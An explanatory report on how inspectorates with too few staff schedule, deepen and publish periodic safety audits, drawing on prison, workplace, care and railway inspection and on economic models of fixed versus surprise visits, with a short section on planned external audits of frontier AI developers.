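# Periodic Third-Party Safety Audits with Too Few Inspectors and Incomplete Public Reporting

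## What periodic audits are for

A periodic safety audit is a repeated check of an organisation, against standards set in advance, by people who do not work for it. Governments send inspectors into prisons, hospitals and schools; private firms audit company accounts, food suppliers and factories. Hardly any audit programme has enough staff to watch everything it oversees all the time. Its designers must decide how often to visit, whom to visit first, how much to examine on each visit and how much to publish. Each decision affects what an outsider can safely conclude from the results.

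### One inspection, from start to finish

HM Inspectorate of Prisons examines prisons in England and Wales. An inspectorate is a public body that checks whether organisations meet set standards, and an auditee is an organisation under examination, in this case a prison. The inspectorate's *Inspection framework* (2025) allows at most five years between inspections of the same prison, though most prisons can expect one every two to three years. This planned interval is the audit cycle. Within it, the inspectorate chooses dates by risk, considering factors such as the time since the last visit, earlier grades, changes of leadership, incident data and the age of the buildings. Using risk to decide which auditees to inspect first, more often or not at all is called risk-based triage.

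By the summer of 2025, several of those factors applied to Pentonville, a men's prison in north London. Inspectors had last come in July 2022, a new governor had taken over in January 2024, and the four wings had not changed since 1842. The inspection began on 30 June, under rules that give a prison no more than 30 minutes' notice. In the first week, researchers gave a confidential survey to randomly chosen prisoners. In the second, a larger team arrived, took keys, talked to prisoners and staff, and read the records. HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Report on an unannounced inspection of HMP Pentonville* (2025) lists an inspection team of 19, including six people from the separate inspectorates for health care and education. Where possible, inspectors back each piece of evidence with at least two others of a different kind.

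The inspectors found staff asleep, reading or absent when they should have been keeping constant watch on men at risk of suicide. They also found a backlog in sentence calculations that had kept many men inside past their release date, most of them probably by a day. In the survey, 44% of prisoners said they felt unsafe. The team graded the prison "poor", the lowest of four grades, on safety, purposeful activity and preparation for release, and one grade higher on respect. It listed 13 concerns. The prison had dealt with three of the 15 concerns from 2022.

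The inspectorate aims to publish within 14 weeks. The prison service's *Action Plan* (HMPPS, 2025) gives the date of the full report as 30 September, a little under 12 weeks after the team left.

Pentonville was one of 40 adult prisons that the inspectorate visited in 2025/26, according to Webster's summary of its annual report. Coverage is the share of auditees, or of one auditee's activities, that somebody examines in a given period. Inspecting every prison once every five years requires coverage of a fifth of them a year, and a three-year cycle requires a third. The Pentonville visit was a surprise, but it was not quite random in the sense used in theoretical models, where a visit is equally likely at every moment. On a five-year cycle, a governor whose prison was last inspected almost five years ago can guess that another visit is due soon.

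### What inspection, audit, evaluation and self-report can each establish

State inspectors have the legal power to enter a place, open its files and speak to people in private, so they can establish how it runs on the days they are there. A contributor to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Reforming prisons* contrasted this with the "virtual prison" that exists in a governor's office or a minister's papers. Nicolette Harrison, writing in *The role of inspections* as a director of the Human Tissue Authority, a British regulator, calls a single inspection a snapshot. An inspectorate may also have no power to order anything. The National Audit Office's *Inspection* (2015), a comparison of five criminal-justice inspectorates, says that inspectorates have only "the power of their voice", while regulators may also intervene and prescribe.

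A third-party auditor is neither the organisation being audited nor the government, regardless of who pays. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. The amount of assurance depends on what the auditor was able to see. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels for AI companies. Near the bottom, the auditor relies on information the company supplies. Only at the top level could the auditor rule out serious deception by the company. According to the paper, the two highest levels are not yet feasible.

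Evaluating a product is narrower because it measures only how the product performs under given conditions. A laboratory could have established how well Pentonville prison's body scanner detected contraband, but inspectors had to visit to discover that many reception staff had no training in it and that nobody used it while inspectors were watching. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that a rigorous test of one AI model does not show how the company guards that model, who decides on its release, or what the company does with systems it never sells.

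People who report on their own organisation have the best access to the facts and the strongest interest in the result. Conflict of interest is the familiar objection to self-reports, but the people writing them may also be unaware of a problem. Half the prisoners in the Pentonville survey said that staff had bullied or victimised them, and the prison's leaders did not know that prisoners felt this way, so even an honest self-report would have left it out. Brundage and colleagues doubt AI developers' internal assessments for the same two reasons, because developers face commercial pressure and are limited in what they can foresee about their own systems.

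In practice the categories overlap. Harrison described plans to introduce "evaluated self-assessments" as a new form of inspection, to help the authority reach more sites. That may be a sensible use of scarce staff, but a count of inspections can then include cases in which the auditee supplied much of the evidence, and readers need to know how many.

### Learning the auditee's condition and giving it a reason to behave

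Outsiders want to learn from an audit what state the auditee is in. They also want the prospect of an audit to influence how the auditee behaves during the months when no auditor is present. If that prospect works perfectly, the inspector will find everything in order, but the programme will still have been worthwhile.

Economic theory has concentrated on incentives. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) belongs to a line of models in which a principal who wants work done safely hires an agent and can pay for an inspection of the agent's work. In this paper's model, the inspection fully reveals whether the agent met the safety standard but nothing else about the agent's conduct. The principal must combine payment and inspection so that the agent finds it worthwhile to comply.

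Inspected bodies also told the National Audit Office that knowing an inspector would, or could, visit had a profound influence on behaviour, but the same study found no systematic measurement of what inspection achieves. Pentonville prison's results cast some doubt on their account. It was inspected five times between 2015 and 2025 and graded on four tests each time, and only one of those 20 grades was above the bottom two. In *Urgent Notification*, his public letter as Chief Inspector, Taylor (2025) acknowledged that an overcrowded Victorian prison is hard to run, but said too many of the failures were "firmly within the control" of the prison service's leaders.

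An audit design that serves one purpose well can serve the other badly. Suppose an inspectorate can afford, on average, one visit a year to check a warehouse for two hazards: sprinkler pipes that corrode slowly, and fire exits that the owner blocks with stock. Keeping the exits clear costs the owner £100 a month in lost space, and the fine for a blocked exit is £1,500.

If the inspector visits every June, the owner clears the exits in June and blocks them for the other eleven months, a practice known as window dressing. But a fixed date works well for inspecting pipes, because the owner cannot hide years of corrosion by tidying up, and the inspector's knowledge is never more than twelve months old.

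Suppose instead the inspectorate draws lots each month, with a one-in-twelve chance of a visit regardless of past visits. A blocked exit then carries an expected fine of £1,500 ÷ 12 = £125 a month, which is more than the £100 saved, so the owner keeps the exits clear all year. This design works less well for the pipes, because the chance of no visit in twelve months is (11/12)¹², or about 35%, and the chance of none in two years is about 12%. Both designs have the same budget. The prison inspectorate's rule is a compromise between them, with visits on unpredictable dates but no more than five years apart.

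### Accountability as a chain

Neither purpose is worth much if nobody acts on the findings. For an audit to provide accountability, someone must examine the organization, someone outside it must learn the result, someone must have the standing to demand an answer, and consequences must follow.

Each link is visible at Pentonville, which the team inspected until 10 July 2025. Six days later Taylor sent the justice secretary an "urgent notification", a letter that the inspectorate must publish and a minister must answer publicly within 28 days. Mahmood (2025) replied in *Urgent Notification* on 7 August, after 22 days, and enclosed a plan. HMPPS's *HMP Pentonville UN Action Plan* put the prison under closer supervision by its regional director and provided for visits from peers to check progress. The inspectorate could not compel any of these repairs, but the procedure secured an answer from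 the minister.

HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *HMP Pentonville* (2026), which records a return visit in March 2026, covers six of the concerns and reports good progress on three, reasonable progress on two and insufficient progress on one, the time men spend out of their cells. By comparison, the prison had resolved three of 15 concerns in the three years after 2022. This comparison makes the later period look somewhat better than it was, since "progress" is a lower bar than "addressed" and reviews of this kind are short visits with advance notice. The prison had also received extra staff, so nobody can say how much the public demand for an answer achieved by itself. In August 2026 the prison's volunteer monitors, in the Independent Monitoring Boards' *Drive for improvement at HMP Pentonville constrained by overcrowding and neglect* (2026), still described conditions as unacceptable and blamed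 overcrowding and underinvestment, which a governor cannot fix.

If a visit doesn't happen, the steps that depend on it can't follow. The five-year rule would have let the inspectorate wait until July 2027 to visit Pentonville. An ombudsman's investigations had already identified some of the failings, repeatedly finding weaknesses in suicide prevention. But it was the inspectors who confronted the prison's leaders with what prisoners thought of the staff.

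Choosing the wrong target is harder to notice, because an inspection still takes place and produces a truthful report. The inspectors might have gone to a better prison that month, or gone to Pentonville and examined only its health care. The health care was good, so their report would have been accurate and reassuring even though the prison was holding men illegally.

Nobody outside can act on a finding until it is published. Under its framework agreement with the Ministry of Justice (2025), the prison inspectorate publishes reports in its own name and shares drafts only for factual correction. The immigration inspectorate had no such protection in 2014, when the National Audit Office found that the Home Secretary was publishing its reports between 43 and 163 days after receiving them. She had also used her power four times to remove passages on national security grounds.

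### Three responses to a shortage of inspectors

The simplest response to a shortage of inspectors is to audit every site on a fixed cycle, made long enough for the available staff to cover them all. With 120 sites and 40 visits a year, each site gets a visit every three years; with 30 visits, it gets one every four years. The rule is easy to explain and treats every auditee alike, but the latest finding on a site is, on average, half a cycle old.

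Triage changes which sites are visited without changing the number of visits. The inspectorate ranks its sites by a score or by the judgement of experienced staff, then visits those where it expects the most harm. If the ranking is good, inspectors find more per visit. But much of the information used for the ranking comes from past inspections and from the auditees themselves, and a site that ranks low for long enough stops producing new evidence that could move it up.

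Reporting less can save an inspectorate work after a visit or hide that no visit took place. The inspectorate may publish summaries instead of full reports, publish late, or count a document review as an inspection. Some of these are ordinary ways to save effort, but they become selective reporting when the public record looks better or more complete than the evidence behind it. The compliance rate, the share of auditees reported as meeting the standard, is especially prone to this because the same percentage can describe every site or only the few that inspectors visited.

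### Why the question now arises for AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have largely assessed their own safety. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that when these companies admitted outsiders, they usually did so under private contracts and could influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Recurring outside audits are now planned. Six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a Russian state agency's account of a White House statement in December, reports that they promised to hire an external auditor by the end of that month. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, the lawyer Jonathan Tam notes in *United States*. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion about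 an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, so even yearly audits may be too infrequent. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Qualified auditors are also in short supply, and Brundage and colleagues consider rapidly increasing their number without lowering quality one of the most urgent tasks.

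## Counting how many inspections the staff can deliver, and how deep

An inspectorate can promise any audit cycle it likes, but whether it can keep the promise depends on its staff. The sum needs four numbers:

cycle in years = (auditees × staff-days per inspection) ÷ (inspectors × field days per inspector a year)

A staff-day is one person's work for one day, so a team of five that spends four days at a site uses 20 staff-days. Field days are the days an inspector has for inspections after leave, training and other duties. The first bracket is the work needed to inspect everyone once, and the second is the work the staff can do in a year.

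### A worked example

A hypothetical inspectorate has 30 inspectors for 1,200 sites, and a proper inspection takes 20 staff-days, including writing the report. Each inspector starts with about 260 weekdays a year. Leave and sickness take 40 of them, training and meetings 30, and accidents, complaints and court cases another 70. That leaves each inspector 120 days for inspections, or 3,600 for the whole staff, enough for 180 inspections a year. At that rate, inspecting all 1,200 sites would take about 6.7 years.

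Now suppose a new law requires an inspection every three years. The inspectorate must carry out 400 inspections a year with the same 3,600 field days, so each can take only nine days. To keep the 20-day inspection, it would need 8,000 field days and therefore 67 inspectors.

Hiring the other 37 would help slowly. If ten trainees each manage 40 field days in their first year, and supervising them takes 30 days from each of ten experienced colleagues, the net gain is 100 days, or five inspections. Britain's workplace safety inspectorate, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has had this problem. According to British Safety Council's *HSE tells MPs it has been under considerable financial pressure*, HSE chief executive Sarah Albon said a hiring freeze about a decade earlier had left vacancies and that filling them had placed a "training burden" on experienced inspectors.

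Field days are also the easiest of the four numbers to get wrong, because accidents and complaints take priority over routine visits. If responding to them takes 110 days per inspector in a bad year instead of 70, only 80 field days remain and the cycle lengthens to ten years, even with no loss of staff. Frequent visits to a few sites also lengthen the cycle for the rest. If the inspectorate visits its 60 most worrying sites every year, it has 120 inspections left for the other 1,140, which are then inspected only once every nine and a half years.

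### What gives way when the duty exceeds the staff

An inspectorate that must do 400 inspections a year but can do only 180 properly may let visits run late, which is at least easy to see, or it may keep up the number of inspections by doing each one less thoroughly.

| What gives way | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| Visits fall overdue | The annual count falls, and more auditees pass their due date or have no inspection on record. |
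| Visits get shorter | The count holds up, while staff-days per inspection fall and findings per inspection may fall too. |
| Desk reviews replace visits | The count holds up if reviews count as inspections, but the share done on site falls. |
| Checks of paperwork replace checks of operations | The count and the days on site may both hold up. Findings shift towards missing or faulty documents, and accidents occur at auditees with good results. |

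An inspectorate has to measure lateness across its full register of auditees, because an average over the sites it inspected last year leaves out the ones it never reached.

Findings per inspection are harder to interpret. In June 2025, HSE's board listed lower rates of "material breach" (significant violations of the law) among its areas of focus (HSE, 2025). A falling rate could mean that workplaces became safer, that inspectors visited the wrong ones, or that they inspected less thoroughly. One way to tell is to send a full team back to a random sample of sites that recently had a short visit and see how much the first inspector missed.

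### Britain's workplace inspectors

HSE's annual count of inspections fell by about a third in ten years, from 20,200 in 2014/15 to 13,200 in 2024/25. These figures appear in *HSE is broke* (O'Neill, 2026), published in a campaigning magazine hostile to HSE's management, but the 2024/25 figure comes from HSE's own annual report. Despite the overall decline, proactive inspections rose by a hundred in 2022/23, to 16,800, according to British Safety Council's *HSE inspections up, but prosecutions down over past year*. HSE (2026) reported a provisional figure of 14,927 inspections for 2025/26, against a target of 14,000.

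HSE's frontline inspectors fell from 1,311 in 2010 to 980 at the end of 2016, according to figures that the union Unite obtained and Construction Enquirer published in *HSE inspector numbers fall by 25%* (2017). Baker's *UK safety regulator responds in full to fewer than a quarter of FOI requests* reports that site inspections then fell by a quarter, from 19,586 in 2017/18 to 14,700 in 2023/24, while the number of inspectors stayed broadly the same, so a loss of staff does not explain this later fall.

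By the formula, either field days per inspector fell or staff-days per inspection rose. Albon's evidence to MPs points to both. Besides describing the training burden, she said that HSE had been "shifting more resources" to sites where an accident could be catastrophic, such as chemical plants. HSE counts its planned inspections of those sites separately from the 14,000, so when an inspector moves to chemical plants, their inspections no longer count towards that total. Part of the decline may therefore reflect a move to more demanding work. Estimating how much would require the hours spent on each kind of inspection.

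Headcounts need the same care. *Health and Safety Executive* (Timms, 2025), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, puts the number of inspectors at 899 full-time equivalents in October 2025, including trainees, managers and specialists. The grades that carry out the operational workplan had 666 full-time equivalents. Dividing the 14,927 inspections by 666 gives about 22 per inspector a year, or roughly two a month. Inspections are only part of the workload, because HSE also completed more than 5,000 investigations of non-fatal incidents within its 12-month limit that year.

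HSE's quarterly figures leave it unclear whether inspections late in the year were as thorough as the rest. HSE made 3,018 inspections in the autumn, against a planned 3,939. In the last three months of the financial year it made 5,311, more than a third of the annual total and well above plan. New staff or a campaign in that quarter may explain the increase. But an annual target also gives managers a reason to favour quick inspections in February and March, and we can't tell from a count of completed inspections which explanation is right.

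A national total would count each inspection as one, however long it took. Over two days in November 2025, HSE made 43 inspections in Hull, 65% of them by trainees, according to the chief executive's report in board papers from HSE (2026). None can have lasted longer than two days, whereas the Pentonville inspection took two weeks. Inspectors still found that 44% of the businesses were breaking the law, and some of the sites were new to HSE or had not been inspected for several years.

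A high number of inspections does not necessarily mean that they were good ones. *Regulatory inspection and the changing legitimacy of health and safety* (Almond and Esbester, 2018) gives 481,000 inspections for 1975, 246,000 for 1985 and 23,470 for 2013/14. The first two figures come from a 1988 book and the last from HSE, so the series may not count the same thing throughout. In 1972, when inspectors were making hundreds of thousands of visits a year, a government-commissioned review under Lord Robens called inspections often "brief, superficial" and unproductive, and proposed that inspectors concentrate on serious problems.

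Local councils enforce the same law in about two million shops, offices, warehouses and similar premises, and their figures fell further. *Council safety inspections fall for eighth consecutive year* (2019), an article by the trade union Prospect, gives the following numbers, except for the last row, which is calculated from them by division.

| | 1995/96 | 2017/18 |
|---|---|---|
| Council safety visits | 450,000 | 52,400 |
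| Inspectors (full-time equivalent) | 1,520 | 500 |
| Visits per 1,000 premises | 348 | 26 |
| Visits per inspector | 296 | 105 |

At 26 visits per 1,000 premises, the average business can expect one every 38 years. The loss of two-thirds of the inspectors explains much of the fall, but not all of it, because those who remained each made about a third as many visits as before. Prospect reports that councils planned around 60% of their visits in advance before 2011/12, but 16% by 2017/18. The rest were reactive, and following up an accident may well take longer than a routine visit. If the 16% share holds across all premises, a business with no accidents or complaints would wait about 240 years for a planned visit.

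The fall in council inspections seems to have stopped, at a low level. HSE's board heard in January 2026 that numbers were steady in 2024/25, but that councils had trouble recruiting and keeping competent staff, and that the same officers also had to do food inspections. Any plot of the trend has to allow for a gap, because HSE's *LA intervention, and enforcement and prosecution activity* records a low response from councils for 2019/20 and no data for 2020/21.

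### Care homes, hospitals and American workplaces

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects and rates hospitals, care homes and GP practices in England. In 2024 Penny Dash, who reviewed the CQC for the government, found that it had carried out about 6,700 inspections and assessments in 2023, down from almost 15,800 in 2019. She also estimated that one in five of the places it had the power to inspect had never received a rating.

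The pandemic interrupted CQC's visits, but much of the later trouble came from a reorganisation. *Evidence on what works in regulating health and social care* (Fenney, Baylis and colleagues, 2025), a review that CQC commissioned from the King's Fund, a health charity, describes the changes. In 2021 CQC split the inspector's job between inspectors, who collected evidence on site, and assessors, who put it together remotely. From late 2023 it introduced a new assessment framework, IT platform and staff structure at about the same time, which left too little capacity to pilot any of them. By 2025 one of its urgent tasks was to complete assessments stuck in the IT platform.

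After the inspectors finish their work, an inspection still has to pass through evidence review, quality checks and publication, and the slowest of these steps limits how many inspections are completed. The basic formula leaves this out because it counts an inspection as finished once its staff-days are used up. If the invented inspectorate makes 180 inspections a year and its computer system can process only 150, the backlog grows by 30 reports a year, and hiring more inspectors makes it grow faster.

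CQC has since begun to reverse the split in the inspector's role and reunite its operational departments. In *Our annual report and accounts 2024/25 published*, a May 2026 statement, CQC's leaders promised "an increasing number of assessments" and faster reports. A higher count will be good news only if CQC also reports how many ratings are out of date and how many services still have none, because it could raise the count fastest by choosing small, simple services.

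In the United States the ratio of workplaces to inspectors is larger still. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) made a little over 34,000 inspections in the 2023 fiscal year. In the 2025 edition of *Death on the Job*, the trade union federation AFL-CIO counted about 1,800 federal and state inspectors and calculated that OSHA would need about 185 years to inspect every workplace under its authority once. Unions want more inspectors and choose their statistics accordingly, but even if the true figure were half that, a fixed inspection cycle would be impossible. OSHA and Britain's councils can't learn the condition of most workplaces by visiting them, so they must depend on complaints, accident reports, the choice of targets, and the effect that a small chance of a visit has on everyone else.

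### Auditing the safety system instead of the site

Some regulators have tried to cover more with the same staff by changing what inspectors look at. Since 2001, Transport Canada has required railways to run a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding hazards, assigning people to deal with them and checking that they did. Government staff can audit this system as well as inspect the track and trains.

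The case for doing so is serious. An inspector who walks 50 kilometres of track learns about those 50 kilometres, while an auditor who establishes that the railway inspects all its own track and repairs the faults it finds learns something about the entire network. Fenney and colleagues add that rules prescribing every procedure are expensive to enforce when organisations differ widely and conditions change fast, whereas a regulator can set the outcome and let each company decide how to reach it. Almond and Esbester trace a similar argument to the regulation scholars Ayres and Braithwaite, who wanted regulators to move money from direct inspection into audits of companies' own compliance work, and to concentrate on companies that "play fast and loose".

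An audit of safety records is useful only if the records match what happens on the railway. In testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, a witness said that Transport Canada's inspectors were doing fewer and fewer unannounced inspections because the department had assigned them to audit safety systems. Unless the auditors came across a problem, she said, "it's really a paper exercise". This is one person's critical account, but official reviews also found weaknesses.

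In 2013 Canada's Auditor General reported that Transport Canada had completed about a quarter of the railway system audits it had planned over three years. The audits were meant to make scarce staff go further, but the department had ten auditors and had estimated that it needed about 20 to cover every railway once in three years. In July of that year a runaway oil train had killed 47 people at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2014 that the railway's safety management system was missing key processes and that Transport Canada had not audited it often or thoroughly enough. A follow-up by the Auditor General's office in 2021 found that the department had improved its planning but still could not show that the railways' safety management systems were making the railways safer.

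These findings are a stronger argument against replacing inspections with system audits than against the audits themselves. The reviewers wanted more and better audits. With little extra work, an auditor can avoid checking only paperwork by picking 20 repairs the company has recorded as complete and going to see them. If three of the 20 are unfinished, the rest of the records deserve less trust, and the inspectorate knows where to send people next.

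Fenney and colleagues add that the company needs the management and culture to make its system work. One analysis of the financial sector found that self-regulation raised the risk of failure because firms never really committed to it. The review found no evidence on how the approach works in small organisations, where the same person may write the procedure, follow it and check it. Australian health and care regulators sometimes accept a formal written assurance from the organisation, but they require outside verification and can impose sanctions if the assurance is misleading.

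### Tired inspectors and inexperienced ones

The formula treats all staff-days as equal. Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel tested something close to that assumption in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020). They used about 12,000 food-safety inspections of US restaurants and other food businesses to examine whether inspectors' schedules affected how many violations they cited, after accounting for other differences between inspections.

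Inspectors cited about 3% fewer violations with each successive inspection in the day, and about 5% fewer when a visit was likely to keep them past their usual finishing time. They also cited more violations after visiting a business with poor compliance. An inspector's schedule doesn't change how clean a kitchen is, so the most likely explanation for the two declines is that inspectors looked less carefully or let more things pass.

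A 3% drop with each visit means an inspector cites about 9% fewer violations on the fourth visit of the day than on the first. A manager who meets a target by adding a fourth visit to everyone's day will therefore report more inspections and fewer violations per inspection, even if no kitchen has changed. The study also suggests scheduling the riskiest sites first and leaving enough time for the last one, which needs no extra staff. Because it is an observational study of food inspectors, it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in a two-week prison inspection, but it gives any inspectorate that records the time of its visits a reason to run the same comparison.

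Inspectors differ in skill, so a planner cannot treat 30 of them as interchangeable. Fenney and colleagues conclude that an inspection team needs people who know the sector, people who know the regulations and people who can listen and persuade, though one person need not have all three skills. They report that CQC's inspectors sometimes lacked knowledge of the services they inspected and lost credibility with them as a result. Some senior staff had come to regard inspecting as a generic skill. If only six of the 30 inspectors understand hospitals, the hospital inspection cycle depends on how many inspections those six can do.

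Experts who know a sector well may be too close to it, which regulators call capture. The review recommends managing that tension rather than switching to generalists. Longer checklists are no substitute for judgement either. Fenney and colleagues cite 1995 research by Braithwaite and Braithwaite, which found that very detailed standards gave inspectors more items than they could realistically check. Inspectors then chose for themselves which items to check, and their results became less consistent. An inspectorate that cuts a visit from 20 days to nine and keeps the same checklist should expect the same problem.

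Team size also affects reliability. One study of CQC in the review found that groups of inspectors agreed more closely on ratings than individuals did, so ratings may be less reliable for small services that see only one inspector. Inspectorates commonly add expertise by borrowing working professionals, but this takes time from those professionals' own jobs. Ofsted, the English schools inspectorate, uses serving headteachers, and a 2017 study found that many struggled to fit inspections around their work. More recently, Ofsted told the reviewers that it had no difficulty finding them.

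The pragmatic review drew on 162 documents, ten expert interviews and meetings with CQC staff. Much of its evidence on expertise comes from case studies and professional opinion, and it gives no figure for how many more problems an experienced inspector finds. Its evidence on training is more concrete. Inspector training was criticised as inadequate under three successive CQC models, introduced in 2009, 2013 and 2023. For the 2023 model, an evaluation found that inspectors' workloads were too heavy for them to engage with the training offered.

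## Choosing between fixed dates and surprise

Once an inspectorate knows how many visits its staff can make, it has to decide how much to tell auditees about the dates. Few auditees can fix problems just for an inspection as easily as the warehouse owner who cleared the fire exits every June. A prison governor can't train the reception staff in an afternoon, and a railway can't replace worn track in the week before an inspection. How much an auditee gains from knowing the date depends on how long the effects of good work last, and economists have expressed this as a condition that planners can use in their calculations.

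### What keeps an auditee working between visits

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose condition is either good or bad. Shocks, such as staff leaving, equipment wearing out or a new process starting, arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year. Each shock resets the firm's condition, and the harder the firm is working at that moment, the more likely the new condition is to be good. The public learns the condition only from inspections, and the firm earns more while the public thinks well of it. The model has no fines.

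Suppose a manager is deciding whether to pay for proper maintenance this week. Maintenance brings a reward only if the good condition lasts until the next inspection, τ years away, and the chance that no new shock arrives before then is e^(−λτ). The manager also discounts future rewards at a rate of r a year, which multiplies the reward's value by e^(−rτ). The next inspection therefore has a weight of e^(−(r+λ)τ) in today's decision. If the manager doesn't know the date, the weight is the expected value of this expression over all the possible dates.

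The rest is a comparison of cost with benefit. Effort produces a good condition at rate λ. Being found in good condition instead of bad is worth 1/(r+λ), because the gain in reputation fades as new shocks become likely. If full effort costs k, as a share of what a firm with a perfect reputation earns, then effort pays when

E[e^(−(r+λ)τ)] ≥ q, where q = k(r+λ)/λ

Varas and colleagues prove that the firm will make full effort if and only if this condition holds at every moment, including immediately after an inspection.

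If r = 0.1, λ = 0.9 and k = 0.45, then r + λ = 1 and q = 0.5. With fixed dates, the incentive is weakest just after a visit, when the whole interval T lies ahead. The condition at that point is e^(−T) ≥ 0.5, so T can be at most 0.69 years and the inspectorate has to make at least 1.44 visits a year.

Now suppose a visit is equally likely at every moment, at an average rate of m a year. Averaging the weight over all possible waiting times gives m/(m+1), which reaches 0.5 when m = 1. An average of one surprise visit a year is therefore as effective as 1.44 scheduled visits, so surprise requires 31% fewer visits.

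Under fixed dates, the weight climbs from 0.5 just after one visit to 1 just before the next, and averages 0.72, so for most of the cycle the inspectorate provides more incentive than it needs to. Random visits hold the weight at exactly 0.5 throughout. The saving comes from removing the excess, which is largest at the end of the cycle.

An inspectorate that saved resources by making one fixed visit a year would encourage window dressing. Effort wouldn't be worthwhile for the firm until the next visit was less than 0.69 years away, so it would neglect its work for the first 3.7 months and work properly for the remaining 8.3. It would start preparing much earlier than the warehouse owner because a shock could undo its work but probably wouldn't.

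The size of the saving depends on how strong an incentive the auditee needs. These figures again use r+λ = 1.

| Required weight (q) | Fixed visits a year | Random visits a year | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 1.00 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 4.48 | 4.00 | 11% |

In each row, surprise visits save a little under half a visit per site per year. That is a large share of the budget where auditees need only occasional visits and a small share where they need frequent ones.

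Both schedules need more visits when the auditee changes faster. If shocks arrive monthly instead of about once a year (λ = 12, with r and k as before), fixed visits must come every 24 days, or 15 times a year, and random visits about ten times a year. Few inspectorates could visit that often, and Brundage and colleagues think AI systems can change this fast.

### Inspecting to learn

An inspector who returns the day after a visit learns almost nothing. Suppose that a hard-working firm comes out of 80% of shocks in good condition, and that λ is 0.9. One month after a good result, the chance that the firm is still in good condition is about 99%. After a year it is 88%, so an inspector would learn more. Purely random visits sometimes fall in that first month, and they waste an opportunity if outsiders would act on the findings, such as by choosing another school or grounding an aircraft.

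Varas and colleagues therefore find that the inspectorate should review each firm at a set interval if only information matters, and visit at random, at a constant rate, if only incentives matter.

They prove that the best schedule for an inspectorate that wants both always takes the same form. After each inspection, the firm has a quiet period with no visits. When that period ends, the inspectorate visits a certain share of the firms immediately and puts the rest in a pool, from which it picks at random regardless of how long each has waited. A fixed cycle is the special case in which it visits every firm as soon as the quiet period ends, and pure surprise is the case in which the quiet period has zero length.

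Their formulas give the price of a quiet period. With r+λ = 1 and q = 0.5 as before:

| Quiet period | Share visited when it ends | Average visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 |
| 3 months | 28% | 1.04 |
| 6 months | 65% | 1.17 |
| 8.3 months | 100% | 1.44 |

The block of visits at the end makes up for the incentive lost during the grace period, when there are no visits. A three-month grace period requires only 4% more visits than pure surprise, which is worth accepting to avoid the least informative visits. Beyond six months, the number of extra visits rises steeply.

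The right balance between fixed dates and surprise depends mostly on money. If visits are cheap compared with the value of what they reveal, the inspectorate will visit often just to learn, and those regular visits will be enough to keep firms making an effort. If visits are expensive, it can afford only a few and needs surprise to make them effective. Surprise is also more useful when effort costs firms more or when the condition being inspected changes very quickly. Varas and colleagues expect limited fines to favour fixed dates, because fines give a firm more to lose, so it needs less watching between visits.

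The quiet period may also differ after good and bad results, which is one argument for visiting past offenders sooner.

These results assume that an inspection reveals the firm's true condition and that no news arrives between visits, but accidents and complaints do bring news. The researchers found that when bad news can arrive between visits, it is often better to inspect more frequently after it does, much as health and safety inspectors already do.

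### When neglect leaves traces

In that model, a firm that slacked in spring can recover by autumn without the inspector ever knowing. Some neglect is harder to undo. A technician who skipped six months of checks can't go back and make them, and an inspector with access to the instrument logs will see the gap. If an inspection uncovers everything since the last one, tidying up before a visit is useless, and surprise inspections are no longer automatically better than scheduled ones.

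The choice then depends on the kind of work the auditee does. Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, cite a result that random inspections give better incentives when the auditee must avoid a breakdown, and fixed dates give better incentives when it must achieve a breakthrough. This result holds for an inspector who can commit to a schedule in advance.

Two hypothetical projects show why. In a research laboratory, honest work has a 10% chance a year of producing the discovery that completes the project, and neglect causes no accidents. In a nuclear plant, neglect has a 10% chance a year of causing the accident that closes the plant, and honest work produces no breakthrough. In both cases, everyone discounts the future at 10% a year, and an inspector who finds any past neglect ends the project. Honest work is worth half as much to the manager as a lifetime of unwatched neglect.

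An inspection can deter a researcher from shirking even if it is far off, because a researcher who shirks makes no discovery, so the project continues and the researcher is still there when the inspector comes. A plant operator who shirks may have had an accident by then, so a visit some years away is a weak deterrent. Deterring the operator requires some chance of an early visit, which a random schedule always provides.

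| | Longest fixed interval that deters | Random visits needed a year | Expected cost, fixed | Expected cost, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory | 6.9 years | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Nuclear plant | 3.5 years | 0.2 | 2.41 | 2.00 |

The cost columns show the expected number of visits over the life of an honestly run project, with later visits discounted. This discounted total is 50% higher for surprise visits than for fixed dates at the laboratory, and 17% lower at the plant. The two schedules would have the same total if neglect did not affect how long a project lasted.

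Real inspectors also miss things. Suppose neglect leaves traces at a rate of δ a year, so that an auditee who has shirked for s years passes an inspection with probability e^(−δs). A second visit soon after the first then detects little, because an auditee who passed last week has had little time to leave new evidence and will probably pass again.

This is a reason to space visits out. It makes fixed dates best for the laboratory and for maintenance work in which neglect raises the risk of an accident only modestly. Above a certain level of risk, the best plan is a quiet period, then a visit with some fixed probability, then random visits at a constant rate. Varas and colleagues arrived at the same form because uncertainty takes time to build up, whereas here the evidence does. The length τ of the quiet period solves e^(−δτ) = b/(b+δ), where b is the rate of breakdowns under neglect minus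 the rate of breakthroughs under honest work. With b = 1 and δ = 5, the quiet period lasts a little over four months. If neglect causes breakdowns twice as fast, it falls to about three months.

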